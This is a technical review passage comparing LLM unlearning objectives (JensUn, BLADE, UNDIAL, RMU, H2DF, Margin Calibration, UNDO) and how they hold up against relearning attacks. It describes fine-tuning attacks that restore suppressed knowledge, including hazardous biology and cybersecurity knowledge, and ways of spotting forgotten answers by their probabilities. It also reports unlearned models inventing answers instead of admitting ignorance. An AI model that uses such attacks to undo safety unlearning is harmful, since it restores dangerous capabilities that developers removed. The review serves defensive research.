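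This changes early training. Let q be the model's probability for the next token of the refusal. Singh and colleagues show that the total size of the gradient on the logits is 2(1 − q) for the KL loss and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) for JensUn's. At q = 0.001, these are 2.0 and 0.007. JensUn preserves the retained answers with a second Jensen–Shannon term, which compares the model with its original self and so has no gradient at the start. A KL loss therefore makes large changes before anything opposes them, whereas JensUn's early changes are small. The trade-off is that a bounded distance also gives a weak signal when the model is far from the target, but this didn't prevent learning in these experiments.

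Singh and colleagues compared the JensUn and KL losses on 100 questions about little-known historical events, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Both reduced worst-case accuracy from 76 percent to 1 percent or less. But when a judge compared each unlearned model's answers to general questions with the original model's, the JensUn model won 48 percent of the time and the KL model 36 percent, where 50 percent would mean no loss of quality. The two losses have the same optimum in principle, so the damage must have come from the path training took toward it.

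A different refusal, "Don't know that", worked equally well, and only 4.2 percent of 4,000 answers to related retain questions were refusals or degenerate text. On RWKU, which was harder, JensUn reduced worst-case accuracy on the question-and-answer part to 6 percent, but accuracy on the retain questions fell from 61 to 42 percent. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of people to forget from 10 to 20 and kept the same settings, the model could still answer 17 percent of the forget questions.

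An objective with an open-ended penalty on bad answers has no endpoint, even if it also trains the model on good ones. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) pairs each forget example with K − 1 "normal" ones, either similar but harmless texts or safe replies. With a smoothing rate r, the forget example's label is −(1 − r(K − 1)/K) and each normal example's label is −r/K. The model unlearns examples with negative labels and learns those with positive labels. Setting r to 0 gives plain gradient ascent. A negative r makes the model learn the normal examples, but it also strengthens the ascent on the forget example, whose loss can still rise without limit.

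The gains varied by model. When the task was to forget 1 percent of TOFU, the best rate raised forget quality from 0.05 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B and from 0.05 to 0.10 on Phi-1.5. On Llama-2-7B, no rate raised it above the 0.007 from plain ascent.

### Uncertainty with a ceiling

A developer who doesn't want to script an answer can train the model to be uncertain. The entropy of its next-token distribution is 0 when one token has all the probability and log V when all V tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Maximizing entropy therefore has a specified endpoint, equal logits, but a model at that endpoint produces random tokens.

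Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, stop earlier. Their loss for each token is

max(0, τ log V − H),

where H is the entropy of the model's prediction and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. When H reaches τ log V, the loss and its gradient are exactly zero. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and τ = 0.5, this happens at the entropy of an even spread over about 179 tokens.

The loss is zero across a whole region of distributions, including some in which the model has forgotten nothing. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.56 and the other 31,999 tokens share the rest equally. The entropy is then just above half the maximum, so the loss is zero at τ = 0.5, but a model that always picks its most probable token still answers correctly. Even at τ = 0.9, the correct token could keep a probability of 0.13 and be far more likely than any other. A judge model found almost no leakage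 from BLADE's trained models, so they evidently don't end up with such distributions, but the loss would allow them.

BLADE gives retention and forgetting equal emphasis. Before each forgetting step, the model takes several quick training steps on the retain set. The forgetting step must then keep the retain loss under a budget. If the loss exceeds the budget, BLADE immediately raises the weight on retention, then lowers it slowly. On MUSE-News, BLADE remained stable when the forget set was four times larger and when four deletion requests came in sequence, while the strongest competing method collapsed in both tests.

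On TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter model, BLADE scored at least 0.80 on a composite of utility, how unlikely the model was to give the forgotten answers, and how little its answers overlapped with the truth. BLADE's closest rival scored between 0.69 and 0.80. On a 3-billion-parameter model, that rival scored slightly higher on two of the three tasks. The composite is a questionable guide, because the retrained model scored only 0.66 when forgetting 1 percent. A retrained model still gives a correct answer some probability by guessing, so a model can score higher by going past the ideal endpoint.

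### An edited copy of the model's own predictions

Random tokens and stock refusals are both far from what the model would normally write. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, instead build the target from the model's own predictions. At each position in the forget text, they take the original model's logits, subtract a constant γ from the logit of the token to forget, and apply softmax. This target distribution stays fixed while the model trains toward it with cross-entropy. If the token's original probability was p, its target is

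p e^(−γ) / (1 − p + p e^(−γ)),

and all the other tokens gain probability in proportion to what they had. The model therefore learns to prefer its second choice.

Dong and colleagues argue that the method is stable because training has an endpoint to converge to, and their runs support this. They compared methods on GPT-Neo, a small 125-million-parameter model, using text it had memorized from its training data. MAUVE measures how closely a model's continuations resemble human text, and higher scores are better.

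| Method and strength | Overlap with memorized text | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.72 | 17 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.67 | 33 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.45 | 66 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.44 | 65 |
| NPO, strength 1 | 0.114 | 0.69 | 27 |
| NPO, strength 2 | 0.038 | 0.03 | 18 |

At mild strength, NPO did slightly better than UNDIAL on fluency. Doubling NPO's strength destroyed the model's writing, but raising UNDIAL's γ from 10 to 30 changed almost nothing, because the unwanted tokens' target probabilities were already close to zero.

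The table also shows that aiming at this endpoint reduces fluency, with a large drop between γ = 3 and γ = 10. UNDIAL lowers the logit of every token in the forget text, including words like "the", for which the second choice may be ungrammatical. Dong and colleagues' variant, which applies only to nouns and names, improves the trade-off. Ji and colleagues object more generally that such hand-made targets lose linguistic information.

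The right γ also depends on how well the model memorized the text. With γ = 3, a token with probability 0.9 gets a target of 0.31, but a token with probability 0.999 gets a target of 0.98. The second token would be nearly as easy to extract as before, even if training reached its endpoint.

### A fixed activation vector

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) sets a target for the model's activations at one chosen layer. Each token produces an activation vector at that layer, a list of numbers that the later layers turn into a prediction. On the forget set, RMU penalizes the squared distance between these vectors and a fixed vector cu, where u is a random direction and c is the length. On retain text, it penalizes any departure from the original model's activations.

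Shkabrii and colleagues split the forget loss into two parts. One moves the average activation to cu, and the other pulls all the activations together. If both reach zero, the later layers receive the same vector for every question. In their example, a model has to forget that an author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If the activations collapsed completely, the model would have to respond the same way to questions about either parent, perhaps by naming the same occupation or by giving no answer.

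RMU specifies the activations exactly but not the text that follows from them. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically that the steering lowers the model's confidence in its tokens, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also reports that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers, and that the best value of c differs between layers. Its adaptive version of RMU works at most layers.

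The direction of the endpoint vector also matters. In CUT, the first version of the method, *The WMDP Benchmark* used directions meant to represent ignorance. It computed each one by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a topic from those for "You are a novice at" it, and warned that a misspecified direction might degrade the model in unintended ways. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one associated with truthfulness. Two 7-billion-parameter models then scored better on a test of truthful answering while also unlearning. The endpoint vector evidently carries meaning for the later layers, so even a random one may have unintended side effects.

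Shkabrii and colleagues' alternative, PINT, has a much looser endpoint. It minimizes a measure of statistical dependence between the final-layer activations and the next token, which is zero exactly when the activations contain no information about that token. A model that collapses all the activations to one point would meet this condition, but so would a model that gives the parents two different, wrong occupations. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that a small RMU loss implies a small PINT loss, but the reverse need not hold. Across eight benchmark settings, PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and utility.

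### Learning the forget set in order to subtract it

Memorizing a text is an ordinary training problem with a well-behaved loss. Ji and colleagues therefore train a small helper model to memorize the forget set and to spread probability evenly on retain text. When the main model answers a question, they subtract α times the helper's logits from the main model's logits. This lowers the probability of the correct answer on forget questions, where the helper strongly favors it, and leaves the main model's probabilities unchanged on other questions, where the helper's logits are flat.

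The helper consists of the first few layers of the main model, with fewer than 20 million trainable parameters. On Llama-2-7B, the subtraction method had forget quality of 0.99, 0.73 and 0.52 when forgetting 1, 5 and 10 percent of TOFU, and utility stayed at the original 0.62 each time. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.58, 0.46 and 0.29, with lower utility. The subtraction method still did some damage when forgetting 10 percent, as overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 98 to 86 percent.

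The helper's training is stable, but nobody specified the distribution left after subtraction. In the two-outcome example, suppose the main model gives the unwanted answer a probability of 0.9 and α is 1. If the helper gives that answer a probability of 0.999, the combined model gives it about 0.009. If the helper trains for longer and reaches 0.99999, the combined probability falls to about 0.00009. The endpoint therefore depends on how long the helper trains. It can also produce odd outputs. After ten passes, a model meant to forget Isaac Newton's birthplace generated the claim that Newton "never existed" and was a fictional character.

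*Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* applies the same idea to weights. The method trains the original model further on the forget set, with a KL penalty on retain data, then subtracts α times the resulting weight change from the original weights. This assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to small weight changes. On Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at α = 0.5 to 0.063 at α = 4, then fell to 0.032 at α = 8, while utility barely changed. The best score is only just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and α had to be found by trial.

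### Rewarding any other answer

Scholten and colleagues do not use the forget answers. Their method, partial model collapse, samples several answers to each forget question from the current model and favors those that overlap least with the original model's output. It then trains the model on the chosen answer and repeats. They prove that the expected reward converges to its maximum if there are no sampling or approximation errors and the starting model gives some probability to an answer with maximum reward.

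This endpoint is a number, and many kinds of text produce it. The models drifted toward hallucinations, gibberish or generic refusals such as "There is no public information", although the reward did not favor refusals. A developer who prefers one of these outputs would have to include that preference in the reward.

The same experiments give a good reason not to push an answer's probability too low. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice form and guessed that the option the unlearned model gave the *lowest* probability was the correct one. After NPO, this guess was often right on the questions where the lowest probability was very small, so an attacker could identify the forgotten answer by its unnaturally low probability. After partial model collapse, this method didn't work. NPO also reduced the probability of the same tokens in unrelated Wikipedia text by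 an average of 12 percentage points.

### A band of losses

If an answer can be too improbable as well as too probable, its target probability should be about that of comparable text the model has never seen. Several recent methods use this idea. *FaLW* (2026) compares the probability of each forget example's label with the model's predictions on unseen data, and reduces the pressure to forget when the example looks unseen. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compares each unwanted token with a few alternatives that the model ranks highly. It allows a chosen fraction of the forget tokens to exceed the margin, and uses the same measure to help decide when to stop training.

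To set the bands for H2DF, Yao groups the unseen texts by length, by the original model's loss and, where possible, by subject. The band for a forget example runs between two quantiles of the average NLL per token in its matching group. On MUSE-News these were the median and the 90th percentile, so the lower edge is the NLL of a typical unseen article and the upper edge is that of an unusually surprising one.

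Let s be the example's current NLL and s_low and s_high the edges of its band. Apart from a small penalty on the weights, the loss is

h(s_low − s) + k · h(s − s_high), where h(x) = w log(1 + e^(x/w)).

The function h is a smooth hinge. It is nearly zero when x is well below zero and rises like a straight line when x is well above it, with a rounded corner whose width w sets. The first term penalizes too little forgetting and the second, with weight k, too much. The slope of the loss in s is

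−σ((s_low − s)/w) + k · σ((s − s_high)/w),

where σ is the sigmoid function. Gradient ascent has a slope of −1 everywhere. The table applies Yao's MUSE-News settings, w = 0.25 and k = 0.5, to the band from 1.4 to 2.2 used as an illustration earlier.

| NLL of the example | Position | Push, as a share of gradient ascent's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | below the band | 98% upward |
| 1.4 | lower edge | 48% upward |
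| 1.8 | middle | 8% upward |
| 2.2 | upper edge | 21% downward |
| 3.2 | above the band | 49% downward |

When the NLL is well below the band, H2DF is almost the same as gradient ascent. Inside the band, the upward push on the NLL weakens until it reaches zero at about 1.90, and above that point the push is downward. Since k is 0.5, the downward push never exceeds half the strength of the upward one. If a single example had its own weights, its NLL would settle at about 1.90 whether it started above or below that value.

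Yao tested two versions. On TOFU he used only the lower hinge, which is open-ended, and added a batch of retain data every tenth step. The target was an NLL at least 0.5 above the example's original NLL. Forgetting 5 percent of the authors gave these results over three random seeds.

| Method | Forget NLL | Retain NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.595 ± 0.196 | 1.300 ± 0.190 |
| Gradient difference | 1.499 ± 0.043 | 1.162 ± 0.051 |
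| H2DF, lower hinge only | 1.528 ± 0.049 | 1.165 ± 0.047 |

H2DF varied much less between seeds than gradient ascent and did less harm to the retained answers. Gradient difference, which has no target, did just as well on both measures, but it used retain data at every step. NPO was nearly identical to gradient ascent in the one seed where Yao compared all the methods, with a forget NLL of 1.561 against 1.560. These runs were too short and gentle for either method to diverge, so they provide little evidence about how much a stopping point helps in longer training.

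The TOFU targets are also in some doubt. Yao took the calibration answers from the remaining authors, but in the standard TOFU setup the model has trained on those authors too. In the seed he reports in detail, the original model gave the two sets almost the same NLL, 0.997 for the calibration answers and 1.004 for the forget answers. If the model had trained on the calibration answers, they can't show how it treats unseen text. The hand-set minimum of 0.5 then probably largely determined the targets, since the final forget NLL is close to 1.004 plus 0.5.

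The MUSE-News experiment, which uses both hinges and no retain data, is the real test of the band. H2DF did not beat SimNPO there. On the benchmark's own metrics, the two methods scored almost the same on forgotten knowledge (45.8 for H2DF and 45.7 for SimNPO, where lower is better) and retained knowledge (38.7 and 38.3, down from 54.1). SimNPO removed slightly more verbatim text. Although only H2DF targets the band, SimNPO put more of the forget examples inside it (14.4 percent, compared with 13.1 percent for H2DF).

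So about 87 percent of the examples missed the band even at the checkpoint Yao selected. He varied the method on 200 validation examples to see where the misses landed.

| Version | Step | Below | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hinges | 40 | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% |
| Lower hinge only | 40 | 43.5% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| Both hinges | 50 | 28.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| Lower hinge only | 50 | 12.5% | 8.0% | 79.5% |
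| Both hinges, with retain data | 50 | 90.5% | 2.0% | 7.5% |

At step 40, the upper hinge cut the share of examples above the band from 47 to 30 percent, and the retain NLL fell from 1.79 to 1.60. By step 50, more than half of the examples had overshot the band despite the hinge. Adding retain data kept nearly all of them below the band. With another random seed, 93 percent were still below it after 50 steps. Yao chose the checkpoint where the share of examples below the band was closest to half, so the reported model was still changing when it was saved.

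Much of this happens because the examples share the model's weights. A training step that raises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of one article also raises it for others, including those already in their target bands. On MUSE-News, the NLL of the forget articles rose by 0.98, from 0.58 to 1.56, and that of the retain articles rose by 0.91. The loss specified a separate endpoint for each forget example, but training moved almost all the examples together. Specifying an endpoint in the loss therefore doesn't ensure that examples reach it, and developers using such a method need to report how many do.

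Reaching the target band doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the articles, either. Yao gives a standard bound on the sampling error of the quantiles, which is about 14 percentage points at 95 percent confidence for a group of 100 calibration texts. The estimated median could therefore be anywhere from the 36th to the 64th percentile. More texts would shrink this error, but they wouldn't fix a poor choice of texts. If the calibration articles are harder to predict than the forget articles would be for a model that had never seen them, the band is too high, and the two hinges will hold the model there as firmly as they would at the right level. An article with the right NLL may also still be recognizable as training data. An attack that uses the model's loss to tell forget articles from unseen ones scored 0.98 before H2DF and 0.95 after it, with 0.5 being chance.

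### Honesty about what is gone

Of these targets, only the refusals have the model tell the user that it doesn't know. *Unlearners Can Lie* treats this as a matter of honesty. It defines an honest unlearned model as one that stays useful and truthful about what it retains and consistently admits not knowing what it has forgotten, even if the user asks again. Confidently inventing answers or giving plausible substitutes for forgotten facts does not meet this definition, and none of the nine methods the paper tested met it.

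RMU came closest, since it removed hazardous knowledge without much loss of utility. But when asked about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks, the RMU model invented a description. On open questions about hazardous biology, it refused or admitted uncertainty only 1.4 percent of the time, slightly less than the original model's 1.9 percent. A version of refusal tuning, by contrast, refused often but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, so it still had the knowledge when it answered "I don't know."

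Refusal tuning on top of RMU raised the refusal rate to 63 percent, but when asked a follow-up question, the model refused both times on only 26 percent of all questions. ReVa made the answers more consistent by changing RMU's endpoint vector. It takes 20 prompts that the RMU model refused, extracts the activation pattern from those refusals, and trains the forget set's activations toward that pattern. The model then refused 61 percent of the questions at first and 45 percent in both rounds. When ReVa was applied after BLUR, another method that scrambles activations, the rates were 64 and 63 percent. However, on multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an option, the model trained with RMU and ReVa chose that option only 7 percent of the time.

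## Do objectives that stop leave the unwanted knowledge easy to recover?

A model can stop stating a fact but still retain it, as refusal-tuned models often do. Researchers test for this with *relearning*, in which they fine-tune the unlearned model a little and check whether the forgotten answers return. If training on a few examples from the data it was meant to forget also brings back answers to other questions about that data, the weights probably still held that knowledge. Anyone can use relearning to attack a model with public weights, and ordinary fine-tuning can also bring the answers back by accident.

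Relearning is the strongest argument against objectives whose training pressure fades or stays bounded. Such objectives may reduce that pressure too early, when the model no longer gives the answer but could easily do so again.

### What counts as recovery

Fine-tuning on the whole forget set would teach it to any model, so the useful test is how quickly an unlearned model relearns it compared with a model retrained without it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports this test on TOFU with Llama 2. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training all recovered the answers quickly. The paper's own method slowed recovery, but not to the retrained model's rate.

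A stricter test keeps the answers out of the fine-tuning data, so a retrained model should ideally recover nothing. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses this test and shows that unlearned models tend to recover the forgotten content anyway. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark unrelated to the unlearning method of the same name, applies a similar rule. In its tests, harmless data partly reversed the unlearning in every case, and did so more effectively when it overlapped more with the forgotten material. BLUR leaves TOFU out of this test because TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a few attack examples may contain the name that another question asks for.

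A model can also pass a relearning test because it is broken. To distinguish such collapse from resistance to relearning, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares how much a model changed on the target topic with how much it changed in general.

### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues applied 14 unlearning methods to 10 percent of TOFU, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In their standard attack, they trained a small LoRA adapter on 20 forget examples and tested the model on others. This substantially restored the held-out answers for every method. For example, after unlearning with GradDiff, a model answered "Chen Wei" when asked for the name of an author born in Taipei. After the attack, it gave the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, in the exact words of the original answer.

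To explain this, they measured the *answer margin*, which is the log-probability of the right token minus that of the most likely wrong token. If the right token has probability 0.02 and the most likely wrong token has 0.4, the margin is −3.0. A positive margin means that the right token is the most likely one. They measured the margin at the position in each answer where the model was most uncertain, because even a model that was never trained on the author can easily predict most of the other tokens.

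At 1 billion parameters, a reference model trained without the forget set had an average margin of −4.01, so the right token was typically about 55 times less probable than the most probable wrong token. The 14 unlearned models had margins between −2.33 and −0.14, so the right token was typically at most about 10 times less probable. Across the three model sizes, 41 of the 42 combinations of method and size ended with a higher margin than the reference model, a pattern Yin and colleagues call the margin cliff. The exception was GradDiff on the largest model, which had lost its general utility.

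### A fading push against a steady pull

The one-token example shows how such a gap could arise. Unlikelihood lowers the logit z by p at each step. Suppose a retain term that shares the same weight raises z by 0.02 at every step. The two cancel when p is 0.02, and training for ten times as long leaves p there. Gradient ascent lowers z by 1 − p, which is 0.98 at that point, so z would keep falling despite the same retain term.

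Yin and colleagues propose the same kind of balance for language models. Forget and retain answers share words and phrasing, with about 44 percent of the distinct two-word sequences in the forget set also occurring in the retain set. Suppressing a forget answer therefore raises the retain loss, which continues to oppose the suppression as the pressure to forget fades.

The theorem applies to a strict local minimum of the forget loss plus a weighted retain loss, where the forget and retain sets partly overlap. It also assumes that the retain term keeps the average log-odds of the right tokens, log(p/(1 − p)), above some floor. The best rival token can have a probability of at most 1 − p, so the margin can't be lower than the log-odds. If the floor is above the reference margin, the model's margin must also end above the reference margin.

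The proof takes only a few lines because most of the result follows from assuming the floor. The fading push makes a floor plausible, but the proof doesn't show that it produces one. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and check the log-odds directly. The log-odds were above the reference margin in 34 of the 42 cases, which establishes the gap in those cases without the assumption. This check doesn't show what caused the gap.

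Fading can't be the whole cause, because four of the 14 methods don't have a fading push in the paper's sense, yet they mostly stopped in the same range as the others. These four are GradDiff, RMU, UNDIAL and PDU, which maximizes entropy under a constraint on retained performance. On the smallest model, GradDiff came closest to the reference and UNDIAL stayed furthest away. UNDIAL's edited target still gives the right token some probability, so its problem may be that its endpoint is too high.

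The theorem also implies that longer training with the same loss won't close the gap, but only if the model has already reached a minimum, where further training no longer lowers the loss. The cliff may also depend on the data. On MUSE-News, 11 of 13 methods ended within 1.1 of the reference margin, so there was hardly any cliff.

### Margin Calibration

The proposed remedy, Margin Calibration, adds a loss that keeps its strength when the right token is already improbable. For each token of a forget answer, the loss is

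(1/κ) · log(1 + e^(κ(m − m_ref))),

where m is the model's margin, m_ref is the reference model's margin on the same token, and κ is 5. The margin is the difference between two logits, since the softmax denominators cancel. The push on the right token's logit is therefore σ(κ(m − m_ref)), where σ is the sigmoid function. It is 99 percent of full strength when the margin is 1.0 above the reference, 50 percent at the reference, and 0.7 percent when the margin is 1.0 below it.

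A second term, with weight 0.05, penalizes KL(reference‖new) on general instructions that are in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Training with both terms takes 80 steps, starting from a model already trained with another unlearning method, and continues to apply that method's loss.

The table gives averages over the 14 methods on the 1-billion-parameter model. ROUGE-L measures how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces in order.

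| Measure | Before | After Margin Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L after an attack with 20 examples | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L after an attack with 100 examples | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Model utility | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With Margin Calibration, recovery from 20 examples fell for every method, from 0.46 to 0.03 for SimNPO but only from 0.38 to 0.28 for UNDIAL. The reduction was smaller when the attack used more examples. For NPO with 100 examples, the scores were 0.36 without Margin Calibration and 0.31 with it.

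The loss of utility complicates these results. The RMU model showed almost no recovery after Margin Calibration (0.03), but its utility was zero. The damage to general knowledge was usually smaller than TOFU's utility score suggests. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 11 of the 14 methods lost no more than 3 percentage points on the two larger models. JensUn was an exception, with accuracy on the largest model falling from 67 to 24 percent, about what guessing would give.

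ROUGE-L is also a poor measure of recovered facts. Singh and colleagues show that "The capital of France is Marseille" scores 0.83 against the correct sentence about Paris, while a correct answer in a different word order scores 0.17. TOFU answers often repeat the question's wording, so a model that has learned only the form of the answers can score well above zero. A retrained model might score more than 0.18 under the same attack, which would mean that Margin Calibration had suppressed the answers too much.

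### An anchor without a stop

Margin Calibration uses a reference value, but its hinge loss is one-sided and keeps falling as the margin drops below that value, so it is open-ended, like the lower hinge of H2DF. The KL term and the original method's retain term may give the combined loss a finite optimum, but not at the reference value.

The models went far past it. The average margin ended 30.8 below the reference on the smallest model and 69.1 below on the largest. For the smallest model, this makes the right token about 10^15 times less probable than the most probable alternative, compared with 55 times less in the reference model.

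The hinge contributes almost no gradient at such depths, so other terms must have caused much of the fall. GradDiff, whose own forget term never weakens, ended 91 below the reference, while NPO ended only 4 below. When Yin and colleagues switched off GradDiff's forget term during Margin Calibration, ROUGE-L after the attack rose from 0.16 to 0.30.

Another version uses no reference model and takes its margins from the model before unlearning. These margins are so high that the forget hinge is largely inactive. ROUGE-L after the attack still averaged 0.20, though utility fell further, to 0.07. These results support continued pressure more than they support the particular value set in the loss.

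Yin and colleagues chose the one-sided form to let margins fall further, which should mean an attacker has to raise them more to recover the knowledge. They prove an upper bound on how much an attacker with limited step sizes can raise the margin. For a model trained with NPO and then Margin Calibration, the bound was 335, while the attack raised the margin by 7.2. The model's margin was only 4 below the reference, so the theorem couldn't guarantee its safety.

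Overshooting can also be detected. The average score on a loss-based membership test like the one applied to H2DF fell from 0.85 to 0.17, where 0.5 is chance. An attacker can reverse the test's predictions, so a score of 0.17 is as informative as 0.83. Across five membership tests, the average distance from chance fell only from 0.33 to 0.32.

A two-sided loss would make the reference a real endpoint. Yin and colleagues instead stopped training once the margin was 2, 5 or 10 below the reference. With NPO, stopping at 5 below raised utility from 0.21 to 0.24 and recovery from 0.25 to 0.27. With GradDiff, utility was zero at every stopping depth. Limiting the margin doesn't limit the damage that training does elsewhere before the margin reaches that limit.

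### The case of JensUn

JensUn is hard to reconcile with the theory that fading losses hide knowledge. Its push on an unwanted token fades as the token's probability falls, yet Singh and colleagues describe its forgetting as "almost irreversible". They trained models to unlearn their 100 historical questions for 200 or 400 steps, then fine-tuned the models for 600 steps on either unrelated facts or the retain set. The table gives the percentage of forget questions that a model answered correctly in at least one phrasing.

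| Method | Unlearning steps | Before fine-tuning | After unrelated facts | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 200 | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| GradDiff | 400 | 1 | 48 | 53 |
| KL to a refusal | 200 | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| KL to a refusal | 400 | 2 | 43 | 51 |
| RMU | 200 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| RMU | 400 | 11 | 14 | 23 |
| JensUn | 200 | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn | 400 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff's forget term never weakens during training, yet the model recovered half the answers. The KL loss and JensUn both train the model toward a fixed refusal, but after 400 steps the KL model recovered about half the answers and the JensUn model recovered 3 percent. Neither a forget term that stays strong nor the choice of endpoint explains these differences. Longer training made JensUn much more resistant to fine-tuning on the retain set, perhaps because the model was still far from a minimum after 200 steps.

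Singh and colleagues also gave the attacker part of the forget set. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on two of the five historical topics, the JensUn model answered 9 of the 60 questions on the other three. Storing the weights at lower precision recovered nothing, although it can expose knowledge that other unlearning methods had hidden.

Yin and colleagues' JensUn model reached a ROUGE-L of 0.45 after the attack, which is only weak evidence against this result because the model had barely forgotten TOFU in the first place. Before the attack, it averaged 0.71 out of 1 on four measures of remaining knowledge. The evidence that JensUn's forgetting lasts once it has succeeded comes from the method's inventors and covers a small set of questions, so I would treat it as promising but unsettled.

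Other endpoint objectives have done worse. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned their BLADE models, which have an entropy ceiling, for one pass over TOFU's forget set and found that this weakened the unlearning for both BLADE and PDU. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that relearning on an 8-billion-parameter model restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity after RMU, and 30 points after Adaptive RMU. RMU had looked much more durable in Singh and colleagues' test.

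Models that appear to have forgotten equally well can also differ in how much they relearn. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares checkpoints with almost identical forget accuracy and similar loss on ordinary text. Adding a term that acts on the model's internal representations consistently reduced recovery. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* reports a similar effect for SimNPO under an attack with 40 forget examples. The paper's representation term lowered the recovery score by about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery throughout the attack), and the score fell with all three random seeds.

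### Matching the ideal model's outputs

If a badly placed endpoint were the only problem, a model that matched the retrained model's outputs should resist relearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then used a KL loss to fine-tune the first model to match the oracle's output distribution on both languages. The loss approached zero, so training had nearly reached its endpoint.

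The matched model learned Korean much faster than the oracle when both were fine-tuned on it. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models with the same output probabilities also have the same answer margins, so closing the margin gap can't be enough to remove the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized model to match the same oracle. It then learned the unwanted knowledge at about the same speed as the oracle. The two runs used the same target and loss and differed only in their starting weights. An output-based endpoint specifies the model's behavior, but many settings of the weights produce that behavior, and from some of them the model can quickly relearn the old knowledge.

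This suggests a practical method that doesn't need an oracle. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted ability with GradDiff, entropy maximization or RMU, then trained a fresh model (the student) to imitate the suppressed one (the teacher), a process called distillation. The students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended partly on the teacher. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher had only 62 percent accuracy on the operations it should keep, compared with 80 percent for entropy maximization, and its student was less robust to relearning.

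Training a fresh model takes a lot of compute, so UNDO only partly damages the suppressed model's weights before distillation. It multiplies the weights by 1 − α and adds random noise in proportion to α. A larger α makes the model more resistant to relearning but requires more training to restore its abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the compute, and needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

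UNDO's gains were less clear on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a model closer to practical use. It consistently slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained too little after damaging the weights, since their distillation data was only 0.015 percent of the size of the original pretraining corpus.

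## What do penalties on bad answers do in preference training and reinforcement learning?

Unlearning lowers the probability of a fixed set of texts. Preference training and reinforcement learning usually also raise the probability of better answers while penalizing bad ones. These better answers often don't supply an endpoint, because the most common preference loss measures only the difference between two answers, and many reinforcement learning runs reuse old answers that the model would no longer give.

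### A loss on the gap between two answers

Developers originally trained language models on human preferences in two stages. They fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single loss, DPO.

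Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For each answer, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The gap h is this number for the preferred answer minus the same number for the rejected one. The DPO loss is

−log σ(βh),

where σ is the sigmoid function and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The gap starts at 0, where the loss is 0.69. The slope of the loss in h is −βσ(−βh), which shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero. Like unlikelihood, DPO therefore has a fading push but no finite optimum. The fading matters in practice, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate.

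The gap can widen even when the preferred answer becomes less probable. Suppose the preferred answer starts at probability 0.5 and the rejected one at 0.4, and training lowers them to 0.05 and 0.0004. The gap is now 4.6, so the loss has fallen, even though the preferred answer has become ten times less probable. The combined probability of all other answers has risen from 0.1 to about 0.95.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains why the rejected answer can dominate training. The logarithm is steepest near zero, so lowering a small probability changes the gap more than raising a large one. In the example, the preferred answer's probability could rise only from 0.5 to 1, which would add 0.69 to the gap. Lowering the rejected answer's probability added 6.9 and could have added more without limit.

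In theory, DPO has a finite target, the distribution that best trades reward against the KL penalty, but finding it requires knowing how often people prefer each answer. If 80 percent of people prefer the first answer, the best gap h satisfies σ(βh) = 0.8, so h is about 14 for β = 0.1. Most datasets have too few comparisons per pair to show that 80 percent. With a single comparison, the recorded preference is always 100 percent, and the best gap is infinite for every β. Even with three raters, all three would choose the first answer about half the time, and the recorded preference would again be 100 percent.

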